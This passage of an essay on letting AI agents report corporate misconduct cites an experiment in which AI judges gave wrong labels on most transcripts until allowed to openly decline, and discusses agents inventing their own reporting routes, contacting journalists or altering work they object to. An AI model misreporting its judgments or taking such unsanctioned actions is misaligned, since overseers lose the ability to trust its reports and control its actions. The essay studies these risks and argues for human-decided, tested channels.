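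The same experiment offers some support for official channels. When the judges could also openly decline to label a transcript, Mythos Preview's share of wrong labels fell from 86% to about 4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 82% to 27%. The judges mostly declined instead of labeling accurately, but people who see an open refusal at least know that something needs their attention. By analogy, an AI agent with a permitted way to take a concern past the lead, and past the chief executive, might be less likely to invent its own, but nobody has yet tested this for reports of misconduct.

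The safest version would let AI systems report misconduct but leave people to decide what to do about it. An agent could send the evidence to a named reviewer outside the chain of command, such as a committee of the board, and perhaps to a regulator if the board did nothing. It would not be allowed to contact journalists, recruit employees or alter the work it objected to. A company could test this by planting cases of misconduct, along with innocent cases that look similar, and counting how many of each the agents report. Some misconduct would go uncorrected because the AI system was right and everyone with authority was wrong, but that seems acceptable while AI systems' judgment is so uneven.

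Employees may also leave reporting to the AI system, or say less in writing once they know that it reads everything. In the earlier example, ten witnesses each have a 20% chance of objecting. If the company adds an AI system that reports half of all problems, but each person's chance falls to 10%, the chance of any objection drops from 89% to 83%. With only two witnesses, the same change would raise it from 36% to about 60%. AI reporting therefore helps most where almost nobody sees the work, and could make objections less likely in a team whose members already watch each other closely and say what they think.
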